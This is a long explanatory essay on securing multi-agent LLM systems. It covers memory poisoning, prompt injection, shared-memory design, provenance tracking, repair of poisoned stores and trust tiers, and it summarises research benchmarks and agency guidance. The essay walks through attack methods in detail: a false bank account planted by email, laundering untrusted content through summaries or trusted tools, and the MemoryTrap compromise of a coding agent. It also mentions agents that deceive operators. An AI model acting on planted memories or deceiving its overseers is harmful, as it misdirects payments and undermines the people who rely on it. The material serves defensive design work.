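# Securing multi-agent LLM systems: choices about memory trust, agent authentication and behavioural baselines

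## Which security choices have to be designed rather than configured?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a text, one small piece at a time. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools. It takes in its instructions and any new information, picks an action, receives the result and goes round again. A tool is an ordinary software function that the model can trigger, such as sending an email, searching a database or making a payment. The US government's definition is close to this one. In NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), an agent system typically consists of at least one generative model and "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools, and larger systems contain several sub-agents. (The title of that document continues with "Super Intelligence", the term that an executive order of September 2026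 requires federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence".)

A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose outputs affect one another through messages, shared memory or delegated tasks. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a systematisation of 197 works on the security of these systems, counts the participants that others can address separately. Two agents running on the same model therefore make a multi-agent system, while a planner, a critic and a verifier inside a single participant do not. Many agents also have a memory store, which is data they save and retrieve in later tasks or sessions. An agent can use it to remember a supplier's payment terms from March to April, but a false statement saved there also persists after the conversation in which someone introduced it.

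In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions in text that an agent will read, so that the agent follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of an applicant who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's LLM to approve it for interview. SQL injection, an older attack, inserts commands into a database query, often through a field on a web page. Programmers can prevent it completely with "parameterised" queries, which make the database engine treat the visitor's text as data, whatever it contains. A language model has no such separation between instructions and data, because it receives the recruiter's instructions, the CV and the hidden line as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Training models to favour genuine instructions or marking untrusted passages makes an attack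 harder, but David C expects that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, as SQL injection does.

A model that can act can become what security engineers call a confused deputy, a component that an attacker tricks into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. Engineers can repair the classical cases, but LLMs are, in David C's phrase, "inherently confusable", so the protection has to come from ordinary deterministic code that limits what the system can do once an attacker has fooled the model. David C's post also passes on a rule from an online exchange between two developers: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Following the rule means deciding, while building the system, which agent reads strangers' emails and which agent holds the valuable tools.

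### Three agents and a false bank account

Suppose a company uses three agents to handle supplier payments. The Reader agent opens supplier emails and summarises them. The Records agent keeps supplier details, including bank accounts, in a memory store that all three agents share. The Payment agent can send money. Someone sends an email falsely claiming that Northfield, a long-standing supplier, has a new bank account. The account belongs to the sender.

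The Reader agent passes on the new account number, and the Records agent saves it over the old one. Two weeks later the real Northfield sends a real invoice, and the Payment agent looks up the account on file and pays. Each step looks proper on its own. The summary is accurate, the record appears up to date, and the payment is the right amount for a genuine debt. The Payment agent is still a confused deputy, because it uses its authority over the company's money to serve the email's author, who has none.

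The email may or may not contain a prompt injection. A filter that looks for instructions could catch a line telling the agent to mark the change as verified, but it would miss a false statement with no instruction attached. Such a statement is still memory poisoning, which means getting false or hostile content into a memory store so that it affects later tasks. The email will be out of view long before the money moves.

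Yang and colleagues distinguish effects that a multi-agent system inherits from its parts, effects that interaction amplifies, effects that appear only when parts combine, and effects such as collusion that make no sense for one agent alone. The Northfield fraud is at least partly inherited, because a single agent that read the email, remembered the account and paid the invoice could have made the same mistake. But dividing the work among three agents also loses information at each handover. The Payment agent receives an account number with no record that it came from an unverified email. How much this loss matters in practice is uncertain, because Yang and colleagues found that only six of 21 evaluations of inherited or amplified effects compared the multi-agent system with a single participant.

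### Telling a setting from a structure

A configuration setting is a value that an operator can change in a finished system without changing its structure. An architectural choice is a decision about that structure, such as which component holds a credential or what the system records about each memory. If the Northfield fraud succeeded and the operator could prevent the next one by changing a value, the problem would be one of configuration. If the repair needed information that nobody had recorded, a credential that nobody had issued or a checkpoint that nobody had built, the problem would be architectural.

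Web security has drawn a similar distinction for some years. OWASP's *A04:2021* (2021), an entry in a widely used list of risks to web applications, separates design flaws from implementation defects because even perfect code cannot fix an insecure design, where the necessary controls were never created. The category remains in the 2025 edition, as MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A06:2025* records. One of OWASP's examples is a cinema chain that requires a deposit only from groups of more than fifteen. An attacker might try to book six hundred seats across all its cinemas in a few requests. Lowering the threshold from fifteen to ten will not prevent this if no part of the booking system adds up one customer's requests. OWASP contrasts design with coding errors and says little there about settings, but the same reasoning applies to them.

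The retention period of the company's memory store is a setting. An operator who shortens it from a year to a month limits how long a false account number can do harm, but also loses true ones sooner. Finding every memory that came from an email and keeping it away from payments has to be designed, because it requires provenance, the record of where a piece of content came from and what it was derived from. If the Records agent saved only a sentence giving Northfield's account number, no setting can recover its origin. The developers can add an origin field today, but it will be blank for old entries, and someone will still have to decide how to label a summary drawn from one email and one signed contract.

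Credentials also involve both configuration and design. Suppose all three agents use one shared key to reach the bank. An operator can halve the key's lifetime in a minute, which halves the time a thief can use a stolen copy. But the bank's server still can't distinguish the Reader agent's requests from the Payment agent's. That requires a separate credential for each agent, and someone has to build the systems that issue and check them. Similarly, a spending limit can be configured only if code outside the model, between the Payment agent and the bank, enforces it. Common frameworks for building agents have no built-in authorisation, so a developer has to add that code first.

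Alerts also depend on design, though less obviously. The company might compare each payment with a behavioural baseline, a description of normal behaviour, and raise an alarm when the difference passes a threshold. The threshold is a setting, and lowering it brings more alarms, including false ones. But suppose the system's trace, the recorded sequence of the agents' steps, tool calls and messages, holds only the supplier's name, the amount and the date of each payment. The fraudulent payment then looks normal at any reasonable threshold because the supplier, sum and time of month are all usual. The unusual event happened two weeks earlier, when one email was enough to replace an account number. A detector can use that fact only if the trace connects the payment to the memory holding the new account number, and that memory to the email.

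The answer to the test depends on what the builders have already put in. If a product records provenance from the start, ignoring memories that came from email may take a single switch, while a company whose product lacks those records would have to change the architecture. Even when a setting exists, it may have no good value. Experimenters found none for one weight used in ranking memories by trust.

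### The guidance of May 2026

Official advice divides security choices differently. The main document is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced on 1 May. Six agencies from five countries wrote it: the Australian directorate's cyber security centre, CISA, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and focuses on agents built on LLMs. It covers attacks on such systems, weaknesses inside them and harm from the agents' own behaviour, with advice on design, development, deployment and daily operation.

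The agencies sort the risks into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when agents hold more access than they need, or when an attacker impersonates an agent or steals its keys.
- Design and configuration risks come from insecure decisions about how to build and provision the system.
- Behaviour risks include agents that pursue a goal in an unintended way, deceive their operators or obey a malicious prompt.
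- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside components, through which one failure can spread.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can reconstruct which agent or decision caused an outcome.

The second category includes both configuration and design problems. An operator can usually correct out-of-date allow lists and third-party components with excessive privileges by editing a list or withdrawing a permission. Poor separation between agents' environments, and permission checks that run only at start-up instead of at every request, usually require rebuilding. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company adds an outside scheduling component to an agent that handles support tickets and gives the component broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on its stored permission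 decisions, and the attacker moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies describe the case as design weaknesses enlarging "a single configuration flaw", which seems right. The company could have narrowed the component's initial access through settings, but checking every request and isolating the billing agents would have required design changes.

Another of the agencies' scenarios resembles the invoice system. A procurement agent has wide access to finance, email and contracts, and other agents trust its output. An attacker compromises a minor tool in its workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted identity. Here too, part of the remedy is a setting, since the company could have reduced the agent's access at any time. The agencies also recommend using agents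 only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and requiring human approval before any high-impact action. A company that follows this advice would not let the Payment agent send large sums without human approval, and might not build it at all.

More detailed official designs are still to come. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) covers ten tenets that NIST, the US standards institute, published in October. NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and that stopping a confused deputy takes four measures together: controlled delegation, minimal privileges, a separation between what an agent may do and what it decides to try, and deterministic access decisions. It concedes that existing standards and technology do not yet meet every tenet. NIST also plans a version of its security control catalogue for multi-agent systems, but the project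 page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), listed no draft of that version when NIST updated it on 20 October 2026.

### Eight ways in which systems differ

Yang and colleagues describe the structure of a multi-agent system in finer detail, using eight dimensions that affect how far an attack reaches, how long it lasts and how much damage it does. They call these "configuration dimensions", but "configuration" here covers much more than values an operator can change, and the dimensions mostly describe architecture. The right-hand column applies each dimension to the invoice system.

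| Dimension | What it describes | In the invoice system |
|---|---|---|
| Communication topology | Which participants can reach one another, and by what routes | Whether the Reader agent can message the Payment agent directly |
| Protocol semantics | The form of messages, and whether identity, origin, purpose and authorisation travel with them | Whether "this came from an email" stays attached to the account number |
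| Principal composition | Who takes part, in what roles, and how independent they are | Whether all three agents run on one model and fall for the same trick |
| Coordination mechanism | How participants combine their contributions into a decision, for instance by voting or through an orchestrator | Whether one agent's word is enough to change an account |
| State architecture | Where stored data sits, who can read or change it, and how long it lasts | The shared supplier records |
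| Membership and trust | Who may join, and which relationships the system treats as trusted | Whether a newly added agent may write to those records |
| Authority placement | Who holds or can delegate privileged capabilities | Which agent holds the bank credential |
| Oversight architecture | Who can watch a run, and how much of it they see | Whether a monitor sees all three agents or only the payments |

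The dimensions stay fixed while an attack moves through the system. Yang and colleagues describe that movement separately, using six interfaces where information or authority crosses a boundary. The Northfield email crosses four of them: admission when it arrives, message transfer when the Reader agent passes it on, state propagation when the Records agent saves the number, and authority transfer and action when the Payment agent pays. The other two are group decisions, and detection and intervention. Blocking one crossing protects the company only if no other route leads to the same payment. For example, a filter on incoming email does not stop a false account number that arrives through a supplier web form.

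The eight dimensions are also hard to test separately because they tend to change together. Replacing private memories with a shared store, for example, may also change the routes between agents, where authority sits and what the monitor can see, so a difference in attack success could have several causes. Yang and colleagues ask researchers to vary one dimension at a time where possible and otherwise to report the coupled changes. They add that the same architecture may raise the risk with one set of models, roles and protocols and lower it with another, which is a good reason to be wary of any general ranking of designs.

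The invoice company has to make three kinds of choices that would be hard to correct later by changing settings. For memory, it has to decide whether the agents should share a store, how far to trust each entry, and what a low level of trust should prevent. For identity and authority, it has to decide how the Payment agent can know which agent sent a request, and how permission to act should pass from one agent to the next. Cloud vendors give similar advice on both. AWS's *Design principles* call for a separate identity for each agent and for memory divided along trust boundaries, and warn that the agent itself is not such a boundary. For baselines, the company has to decide what to record about its agents' normal behaviour, and establish how reliably a departure from it shows that an attacker has taken control of an agent.

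## When should agents share a memory store?

The invoice company's Reader, Records and Payment agents share one memory store. Sharing saves work because the Payment agent can look up what the Records agent has already learned about a supplier. But as soon as one agent saves a false statement, all three can retrieve it.

### How a false memory spreads

The false account number for Northfield spreads beyond the entry where the Records agent first saved it. After paying the false account, the Payment agent saves a note of the payment that includes the number. At the end of the month, the Records agent condenses its notes into a summary for each supplier and includes the number in Northfield's. The store now holds the false number in three entries, and an agent that finds all three has some reason to think the number is well established.

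Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested a similar deception on personal assistants in *When Agents Remember Too Much*. In their main example, an email falsely announces that a colleague's address has changed. The assistant saves the new address and, when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, sends the message to the attacker. Across five agent designs and four language models, about 98% of the planted memories got into the store, and about 60% influenced a later task. The attacker only had to send an email, whereas AgentPoison (2024) assumed direct access to the memory store and MINJA (2025) assumed the attacker could talk to the agent.

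Some false memories fail before they cause harm. In *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark of 310 cases run on 24 combinations of memory system, agent software and model, 84% of attacks passed the writing stage and 76% also passed recall. The largest drop came after recall, with the memory shaping the agent's decision in 54% of cases. Most of those attacks then caused harm, and 50% of all attacks ran to completion.

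The copying stage is harder to observe because an experimenter has to distinguish the original entry from later entries derived from it. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) did this for five memory systems in *MemoryDojo*. They planted one hostile instruction in the result of a single tool call, then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks. Whenever the instruction reappeared in a later session, they checked whether it came from entries written during the attack or from entries the agent had created or rewritten since. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, these later entries contributed to the instruction's return in 18% to 40% of those sessions, depending on the memory system. When the experimenters tailored the attack's wording to each system, the range rose to between 37% and 63%.

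The memory systems also differed in how often they retrieved the poisoned text. Graphiti and A-MEM both stored it in nearly every run, but A-MEM retrieved it in 90% of later tasks and Graphiti in 33%. A-MEM searches whole notes, while Graphiti returns short facts about how things are related, which may not include the hostile text. All these runs used one agent at a time, so they don't directly measure spread between agents, but a second agent that reads the same store would find the same copies.

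### What agents save and what they retrieve

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, examined how hostile content gets into a store in the first place. They identify four write channels, which differ in what starts the write and what decides its content. (The system prompt, which governs one of them, is the developer's standing instructions to the model.)

| Write channel | What starts the write | What decides the content | In the invoice system |
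|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that tells the agent to remember something | The text itself | An email asks the agent to remember a new account |
| Standing policy | New content that seems worth keeping | The model's reading of a rule in the system prompt | The Records agent saves any change to a supplier's details |
| Compaction | A full context window or the end of a session | The model's summary | A month of correspondence becomes one summary |
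| Experience to procedure | A finished task that looks reusable | The model's judgement | One payment to Northfield becomes the procedure for all later ones |

Dash and colleagues describe six classes of attack on these channels. An attacker can command the agent to remember something, attach the command to a reply that the user is likely to give, or repeat a claim to make it more likely to survive compaction. The other three attacks contain no command. The attacker instead plants a false fact of the kind that the agent is meant to keep (as in the Northfield email), an invented record of a past success, or a hostile step inside a task that the agent will turn into a procedure.

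The MPBench benchmark tested two agent products, OpenClaw and HERMES, on 3,240 cases. HERMES saved the hostile content in 67% of cases on average and OpenClaw in 34%. When the content was in memory, it influenced a later session 65% of the time in HERMES and 17% in OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each class of attack implies that attacks succeed at both stages in roughly 43% of HERMES cases and 5% of OpenClaw cases. The gap in saving was even wider for false facts alone, which HERMES saved in 65% of cases and OpenClaw in 8%.

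Dash and colleagues attribute much of this to two design decisions. HERMES has a more permissive rule than OpenClaw about what to save and compacts its memory sooner. It also places saved memory in the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent calls a search tool. They conclude that writing and retrieving freely helps an agent with long tasks but also enlarges the attack surface. The evidence for the larger attack surface is fairly good, although both products ran on a single model and differ in other ways. MPBench did not measure how well the agents did their ordinary work, so the claim about long tasks rests on designers' reasons for building memory this way. Dash and colleagues also excluded stores that several users share.

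Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested more models and compared the sources of a memory. They ran each of the benchmark's 1,227 cases twice, once with clean memory and once after an attacker had added to it, and checked whether the agent's answer to a task matched the correct behaviour or the attacker's. With clean memory, agents built on ten different models were right 94% of the time on average. With poisoned memory and no defence, they followed the attacker in 63% of cases, ranging from 55% for GPT-4o to 67% for GPT-5. The rate was highest, at 77%, for memories that take effect only when a particular kind of task comes up. These figures are not comparable with those for OpenClaw and HERMES, which could decline to save a memory, because the undefended systems in *MemPoison* saved everything.

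Agents seem to give a false memory about the same weight whoever supplied it. Corruption averaged 60.6% when the false memory came from a user's message, 63.8% when it came from a tool and 63.9% when it came from another agent. Gao and colleagues conclude that tools and other agents are the more critical route, but the gap is about three points, and results for single models varied by one to five points between runs. For GLM-4-32B the order was reversed, with user messages the most damaging at 68%. The company is therefore no safer for having the Records agent, rather than an outsider, tell the Payment agent about the new account.

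The format of the store made a larger difference. Corruption was 68% when the system kept whole passages, 63% when it kept notes and summaries alongside them, and 57% when it broke everything into separate facts. Retrieving more memories for each task also raised corruption, but accuracy with clean memory stayed level once the agent retrieved at least one. So the conflict between usefulness and security may be milder for retrieval than Dash and colleagues suggest, at least on tasks as short as these. The conflict is severe when the system blocks all writing to memory. When Gao and colleagues refused every new memory, corruption fell to 3.7%, but accuracy on tasks that needed a genuine update fell to 2.2%.

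### A case in a product

Cisco researchers found a way to compromise the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used coding agent, and later called it MemoryTrap. If a user let the agent set up an untrusted code repository, hostile content could reach the memory files of all that user's projects and survive a restart. The version they tested loaded the first 200 lines of these files into the system prompt, so the model treated them as high-authority instructions. In the demonstration, the compromised agent advised a user to put a secret key directly into shared source code and gave no warning.

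Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 with a structural change, removing user memories from the system prompt. It also told Cisco that it considers the user of a machine fully trusted, and that users are responsible for checking the software they bring in. That boundary is defensible for one developer on one laptop, but it fits less well where several agents write to the same store, because a program acting in a user's name may be following a stranger's instructions.

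In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco researcher Idan Habler warns that one poisoned memory can pass between sessions, users and subagents. The published demonstration shows only the spread between sessions, on a single user's machine. Spread to other users is still a prediction, but a plausible one for any product whose users share a memory store.

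### Four ways to divide memory

According to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), current multi-agent frameworks mostly either let agents share all memory or give each agent a store that no other agent can read. A company can also divide memory by user or task, or keep private stores and add a shared area only for entries that have passed review.

| Arrangement | What one false entry can reach | Useful knowledge lost | What is duplicated |
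|---|---|---|---|
| One common store | Every agent, user and task that retrieves it | None | Very little |
| A store per agent | One agent directly, and others through its messages | Whatever an agent learned but did not pass on | Facts that several agents need, in copies that may come to disagree |
| A store per user or task | Every agent working for that user or on that task | Lessons from other users and tasks | Facts that hold everywhere, such as the company's payment rules |
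| Private stores with a reviewed shared area | One agent's notes, or every agent if the entry passes review | Entries that are waiting for review or failed it | Approved entries, which exist in a private and a shared version |

A shared store is the most exposed arrangement, and *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) lists other drawbacks: clutter, agents competing to write to the same place, and a lack of role-aware access control. These problems grow when the store serves several people. *GateMem* (2026) is a benchmark of 91 long episodes in which one agent keeps memory for several parties. The agent must be useful to those entitled to the information, withhold it from others and forget it on request. These three aims conflicted across a range of memory designs and models.

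Giving each agent its own store can severely hurt performance when the agents' tasks depend on one another. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), pairs of agents running on GPT-6 Astra each needed a value that the partner held. With a shared store, both agents succeeded in 49 of 50 trials. With private stores, they never succeeded, though they kept writing values and searching for the partner's. This was almost inevitable, because private stores gave them no way to exchange the values. The invoice company's agents could send values in messages instead. But the Records agent would then also send the false account number, so private stores alone would not prevent the Northfield fraud.

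Dividing memory by user or task limits how widely a false entry spreads. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues gave some of their agents a mixture of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with one memory for all the tasks. In four of the five memory systems, poison aimed at one kind of task also affected other kinds, but less often than it affected its target. Separating memory by kind of task would have prevented only this smaller part of the damage. Similarly, if the company keeps a separate store for each supplier, the false email can't affect payments to other suppliers, but the Payment agent will still find it when it looks up Northfield's account. *MemPoison* (2026), a paper published in May and unrelated to the benchmark of the same name, points out that an attacker can still reach a strictly separated store through web pages, shared documents and incoming email.

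A reviewed shared area deals with the targeted case better. The Reader agent can note privately that an email claims Northfield has a new account. The note enters the shared supplier records only after someone has called Northfield on a number already on file, and the Payment agent reads only those records. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents such a design as a hypothesis. In that design, a person or an explicit procedure makes the final decision, and the system records where each entry came from.

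Some experimental evidence supports checking entries when they move. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds checks at four points: when an agent writes a memory, when it retrieves one, when an entry moves from a private store to the shared one, and when another agent reuses it. In a simplified test of choosing actions, the four checks together defended successfully in 88.4% of cases, against 65.0% for a filter at retrieval alone that used the same risk scores. The comparison does not show how much the check on sharing contributed. The scores also drew on feedback from the benchmark's correct answers, which a company would not have, and the attackers did not know about the defence. These conditions favour the defence, so the gain may not be as large in practice.

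Selective sharing can also help when nobody is attacking. In *Learning to Share* (2026), teams of agents worked in parallel and a trained component chose which intermediate results to put in a common memory. This cut duplicated work and raised the success rate. Sharing every result also saved time, but accuracy fell because the memory then included irrelevant and misleading steps.

For the invoice company, the evidence favours a small shared memory area. Supplier accounts belong in it because several agents need them and someone can check them. The Reader agent's impressions of an email do not, since no other agent needs them. Checking each account change by phone takes staff time and delays genuine changes, but suppliers rarely change banks. If agents exchanged hundreds of intermediate results an hour, staff could not make a call for each one, and the company would have to choose between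 automatic checks and wider exposure to bad entries.

### Partitions in practice

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* recommends dividing memory by session, user, customer organisation, agent or group, depending on which boundaries matter for the work. Each partition is a namespace, which works like a folder path, and the system fills in the user or session identifier at call time. Access rules outside the model specify which namespaces each agent may read or write, and the access layer blocks requests for any others, whether they result from error or manipulation.

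This design allows agents to share memory if someone has decided that they should. AWS gives the examples of product information that all support agents read and a working area for one team. The invoice company might create one namespace for the Reader agent's notes, one for the Records agent's drafts and one for approved supplier details. The Payment agent could read only the approved supplier details, and only the review step could write to that namespace. Like separate bank credentials, these rules require each agent to have its own identity.

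AWS also recommends signing sensitive records and checking the signature on every read. This catches changes made by an intruder who bypasses the normal route for writing records. It would not catch the false Northfield entry, which would have a valid signature because the Records agent wrote it by the normal route. Content checks have to cover every route into the store. AWS's *Secure agent memory and state* warns that companies often validate external input but not tool outputs, messages between agents or automatic summaries. In the invoice system, the account number travels by those routes after the first email.

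### Removing a false entry and its copies

Suppose the real Northfield rings in May to ask why it has not been paid. An employee finds the false account number and deletes the entry, but the number remains in the Payment agent's note of the earlier payment and in the monthly summary. When the next invoice arrives, the Payment agent may find the summary and pay the wrong account again. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how contamination can reappear from summaries, search indexes and copies after a clean-up that seemed successful.

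The simplest remedy is to give entries an expiry date, but this would have prevented the first false payment only if entries lasted less than two weeks. If an agent summarises an entry on its last day, the summary also gets a new expiry date, so the content stays in the store for longer. Poison does not reliably fade by itself either. In the longer runs by Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, its effect weakened over time in four memory systems, but in Letta it still influenced about 15% of tasks more than thirty sessions later. Letta keeps some memory permanently in view, and the poison had apparently been stored there. When Letta's store already held a long, harmless history, the poison showed no effect on later tasks.

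Versioned history goes further by keeping the old value whenever an entry changes, so the employee can see Northfield's previous account number and restore it. In AWS's product, the process that consolidates memories marks outdated records as invalid and keeps them. But history alone does not show which other entries relied on the false one. The employee could return the whole store to its state before the email, but would lose every genuine change made since then.

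To remove only what is false, the system needs each entry's provenance. The payment note would point to the account entry, the account entry to the email, and the monthly summary to the note and everything else it condensed. Software can trace these links from the email to everything derived from it. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) specifies a safe order for the repair. The system first withdraws everything that depends on the false entry, then rebuilds what it can from sound sources, and returns each item to use only after validating it. Otherwise an agent could copy the number from a live summary during the repair.

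*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared several repair methods on 150 cases in which a faulty memory had already produced a wrong answer. Deleting the memories that the agent had retrieved corrected the answer in 34.0% of cases. Clearing the whole store corrected 40.7% but also destroyed every good memory. Asking a language model to judge what needed repair corrected 77.3%. The paper's own method, which follows recorded dependencies and reruns only the affected steps, corrected 85.3% and kept all the good memories.

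A repaired store that produced a correct answer once did not always do so again. When Wang and colleagues repeated the question, 26.6% of the recovered cases failed, compared with 12.1% for the language-model judge. Rerunning nearly all the steps cut the failure rate to 7.1% but took about four times as many calls to the model. The experiment is also a weaker test of how the method handles copies than its design suggests. Of 143 derived memories that might have needed removal, the method classified 141 as still having independent support, and it withdrew none. Its test for support is lenient because one sound source is enough, even if that source backs only part of the entry. A Northfield summary that drew on the false email and a genuine contract could pass because of the contract alone.

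Simpler methods also struggle with mixed entries. *memorywire* (2026) planted 30 hostile entries in a store and tested seven ways of recovering from them. It scored each on how much poison it removed, how much useful memory it kept and whether the poison came back, on a scale where doing nothing and deleting everything both earn zero. Removing all entries from untrusted sources did best, scoring 0.64, and cleared every type of poison except the type entangled with legitimate memories. Software that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036 because the false statements were plausible. In *MemSecBench*, selective repair succeeded in 56.1% of cases where the poisoning had worked, and damage to good memories was the main reason for failure.

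These methods depend on records made before the attack. Wang and colleagues assume that the agent's software logs each memory it reads and each entry it writes, and that someone has already identified the false memory. If the log is missing links between memories and entries, the repair will miss copies. Reconstructing those links afterwards may be impossible, because a summary that merges twenty notes into a paragraph does not record which note supplied which words. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, also points to a conflict between keeping a history that nobody can alter, which is best for investigating an attack, and erasing a person's data on request. Before records accumulate, the company would have to decide which parts of its history it can erase.

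Even a complete repair covers only the agents' own records. Wang and colleagues' method can correct Northfield's account number, its copies and the next payment, but it cannot recover money already sent. The company can get that money back only if the bank can reverse the transfer.

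## What should decide how far a stored memory is trusted?

The Payment agent cannot check every fact it retrieves, so the company needs a rule for which stored entries the agent may use to decide where money goes. The usual method is a trust tier, a label that determines what an agent may do with a stored memory. Software can assign the tier from the memory's content, from a record of how the memory was derived, or from the channel on which the information arrived. For the false Northfield entry, the content looks like any other account number, the derivation record leads back to an email if one was kept, and the channel was an inbox that anyone can write to.

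### Scoring the content

A content-based scheme rates how believable or harmless an entry looks and keeps only entries above a threshold. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested such a scheme on an agent that answers questions about hospital records. The attacks tried to plant a false memory that one patient's data was now stored under another patient's number. A language model and fixed checks gave each candidate memory a score from 0 to 1, based on signs such as unsafe code, irrelevance to the question and known poisoning phrases.

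With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, no candidate scored above 0.4 and the defence rejected all 23, so the memory was free of poisoned entries only because it was empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the defence accepted 82 of 151 candidates, 54 of them poisoned. All 82 scored 1.0, so no threshold could have separated the poisoned entries from the 28 harmless ones. Newer models would probably catch such crude instructions more often, but the Northfield email contains nothing that crude.

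*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) shows how an attacker can exploit a content score. Singh's memory system keeps a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as a supplier's account number. Each new statement shifts these probabilities according to its reliability, which a language model estimates from the wording. Confident statements scored 0.95 on average and hedged ones 0.23. This helps when confident people tend to be right. On a synthetic test of conflicting statements, the system was right 100% of the time, compared with 67% for a memory that keeps only the latest value. But an attacker can sound confident too, and a false statement that Singh phrased as confirmed and verified scored 0.96. Singh wrote both the statement and the scorer, so the result shows that the weakness exists but not how common it is in real products.

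Singh proposes scoring the source as well as the wording and using the lower score, so that confident wording can never raise an entry's score above its source's. A simulation set four trusted statements against up to 50 false ones from a source rated 0.2. Under the combined rule, the false statements never prevailed in 400 trials at each size of attack. They prevailed every time when the memory kept the latest value or relied on wording alone, and once there were ten of them when it followed the majority.

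The arithmetic shows why sending more emails did not help the attacker. If only two account numbers are possible, a statement with reliability *r* multiplies the odds in favour of its number by *r*/(1 − *r*). When *r* is 0.2, the multiplier is a quarter, so each additional false email makes the false number less likely. At 0.5 the multiplier is one, and the email has no effect. At 0.6 it is 1.5, and fifty emails multiply the odds in favour of the false number by about 640 million, whereas four trusted statements with reliability 0.95 multiply the odds in favour of the true number by about 130,000. The boundary was similar in Singh's simulations, where the defence held at any volume for sources rated 0.5 or lower and failed above about 0.55.

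The same arithmetic also penalises true corrections. When Singh sent them through a source rated 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average. If Northfield really changed banks and announced it only by email, the memory's confidence in the old account would rise.

The rule also fails if the source score describes the wrong source. Singh sent the false statement through a trusted tool that had read the attacker's data, and attack success returned to 100%. It dropped to 0% again only when the tool's output inherited the low score of the original source. Doing this in a working system requires taint tracking, which carries the label "untrusted" from a source to everything derived from it. Singh describes it as a requirement of the defence but did not build it.

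### Following the derivation

An agent can accidentally launder content, making something from an untrusted source appear to come from a trusted one. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had language models condense what an agent had seen into short memories, without asking them to keep track of sources. The memories often presented text from an outside page as the user's own habit or workflow. In scenarios based on banking, travel and office tasks, this happened in 96% to 100% of malicious cases, even where few attacks led to a harmful action. With one small model, 8% of attacks succeeded, but 99% of the memories had lost their true origin. A low rate of successful attacks therefore doesn't show that stored memories are labelled with the right source.

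Xu, Xiao and colleagues propose that a claim should have no more authority than the least trusted source supporting it. To apply this rule, the system has to know which sources support which claims. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) records this by linking each new memory to the earlier entries that the model had in view when it wrote it. Each link has a strength between 0 and 1, and the new memory takes the lowest trust tier among the entries whose links exceed a threshold. Every entry also has a cryptographic signature, but signatures alone stopped only one of three scripted attacks, because an agent also signs its own summaries of hostile documents. Adding the links stopped all three.

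The weak point is deciding how strong a link is. If a language model judges how much each earlier entry influenced the new one, small losses accumulate. Suppose the score starts at 0.9 for the first step and falls by 30% with each later step, and the threshold is 0.3. The "untrusted" label then survives three rounds of summarising, where the score is 0.44, but not five, where it is 0.22. When no link passes the threshold, MemLineage by default treats the memory as trusted, so the Northfield number could lose its label simply because the Records agent kept summarising its own summaries.

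The alternative is to give full strength to every entry that was in view. The label then survives any number of summaries as long as the software records the links, but it also spreads to notes that the email never influenced. Ouyang and Hou also offer a stricter default, which blocks sensitive actions based on a memory with no recorded parent. Instructions that the user saved directly have no parent, so this default blocks legitimate ones too.

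### Binding authority to the channel

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that a tier should rest on something the attacker cannot rewrite. An attacker chooses the words of an email, and those words can survive a summary that drops the link to their source. But the email still arrived through the public inbox. Louck describes three ways of laundering such content, which in the invoice system might look like this:

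- **The agent's own summary.** The Records agent rewrites the email as a note about Northfield, and the note looks like the agent's own knowledge.
- **A trusted tool that repeats untrusted content.** The Reader agent sends the email's attachment to a document converter, and the account number comes back as the output of a tool the company trusts.
- **Manufactured agreement.** The attacker sends the same number by email, on a false invoice and through a web form, so that three entries seem to confirm one another.

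In Louck's design, a monitor outside the model labels each memory when the agent writes it. The label depends only on the channel the information came through: the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or an untrusted outside source. Information from the user or a trusted tool may support a consequential action, such as a payment or a change of settings. The agent's own notes may inform its answers, and outside content cannot support an action.

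Anything derived from untrusted content inherits the "untrusted" label, even if the new wording looks harmless, so summarising untrusted text cannot make it trusted. The monitor cannot inspect the internals of most tools, so it checks their inputs. A tool's output counts as trusted only if the tool is on an approved list and all its inputs were trusted. The document converter's output is therefore untrusted whenever the original document is.

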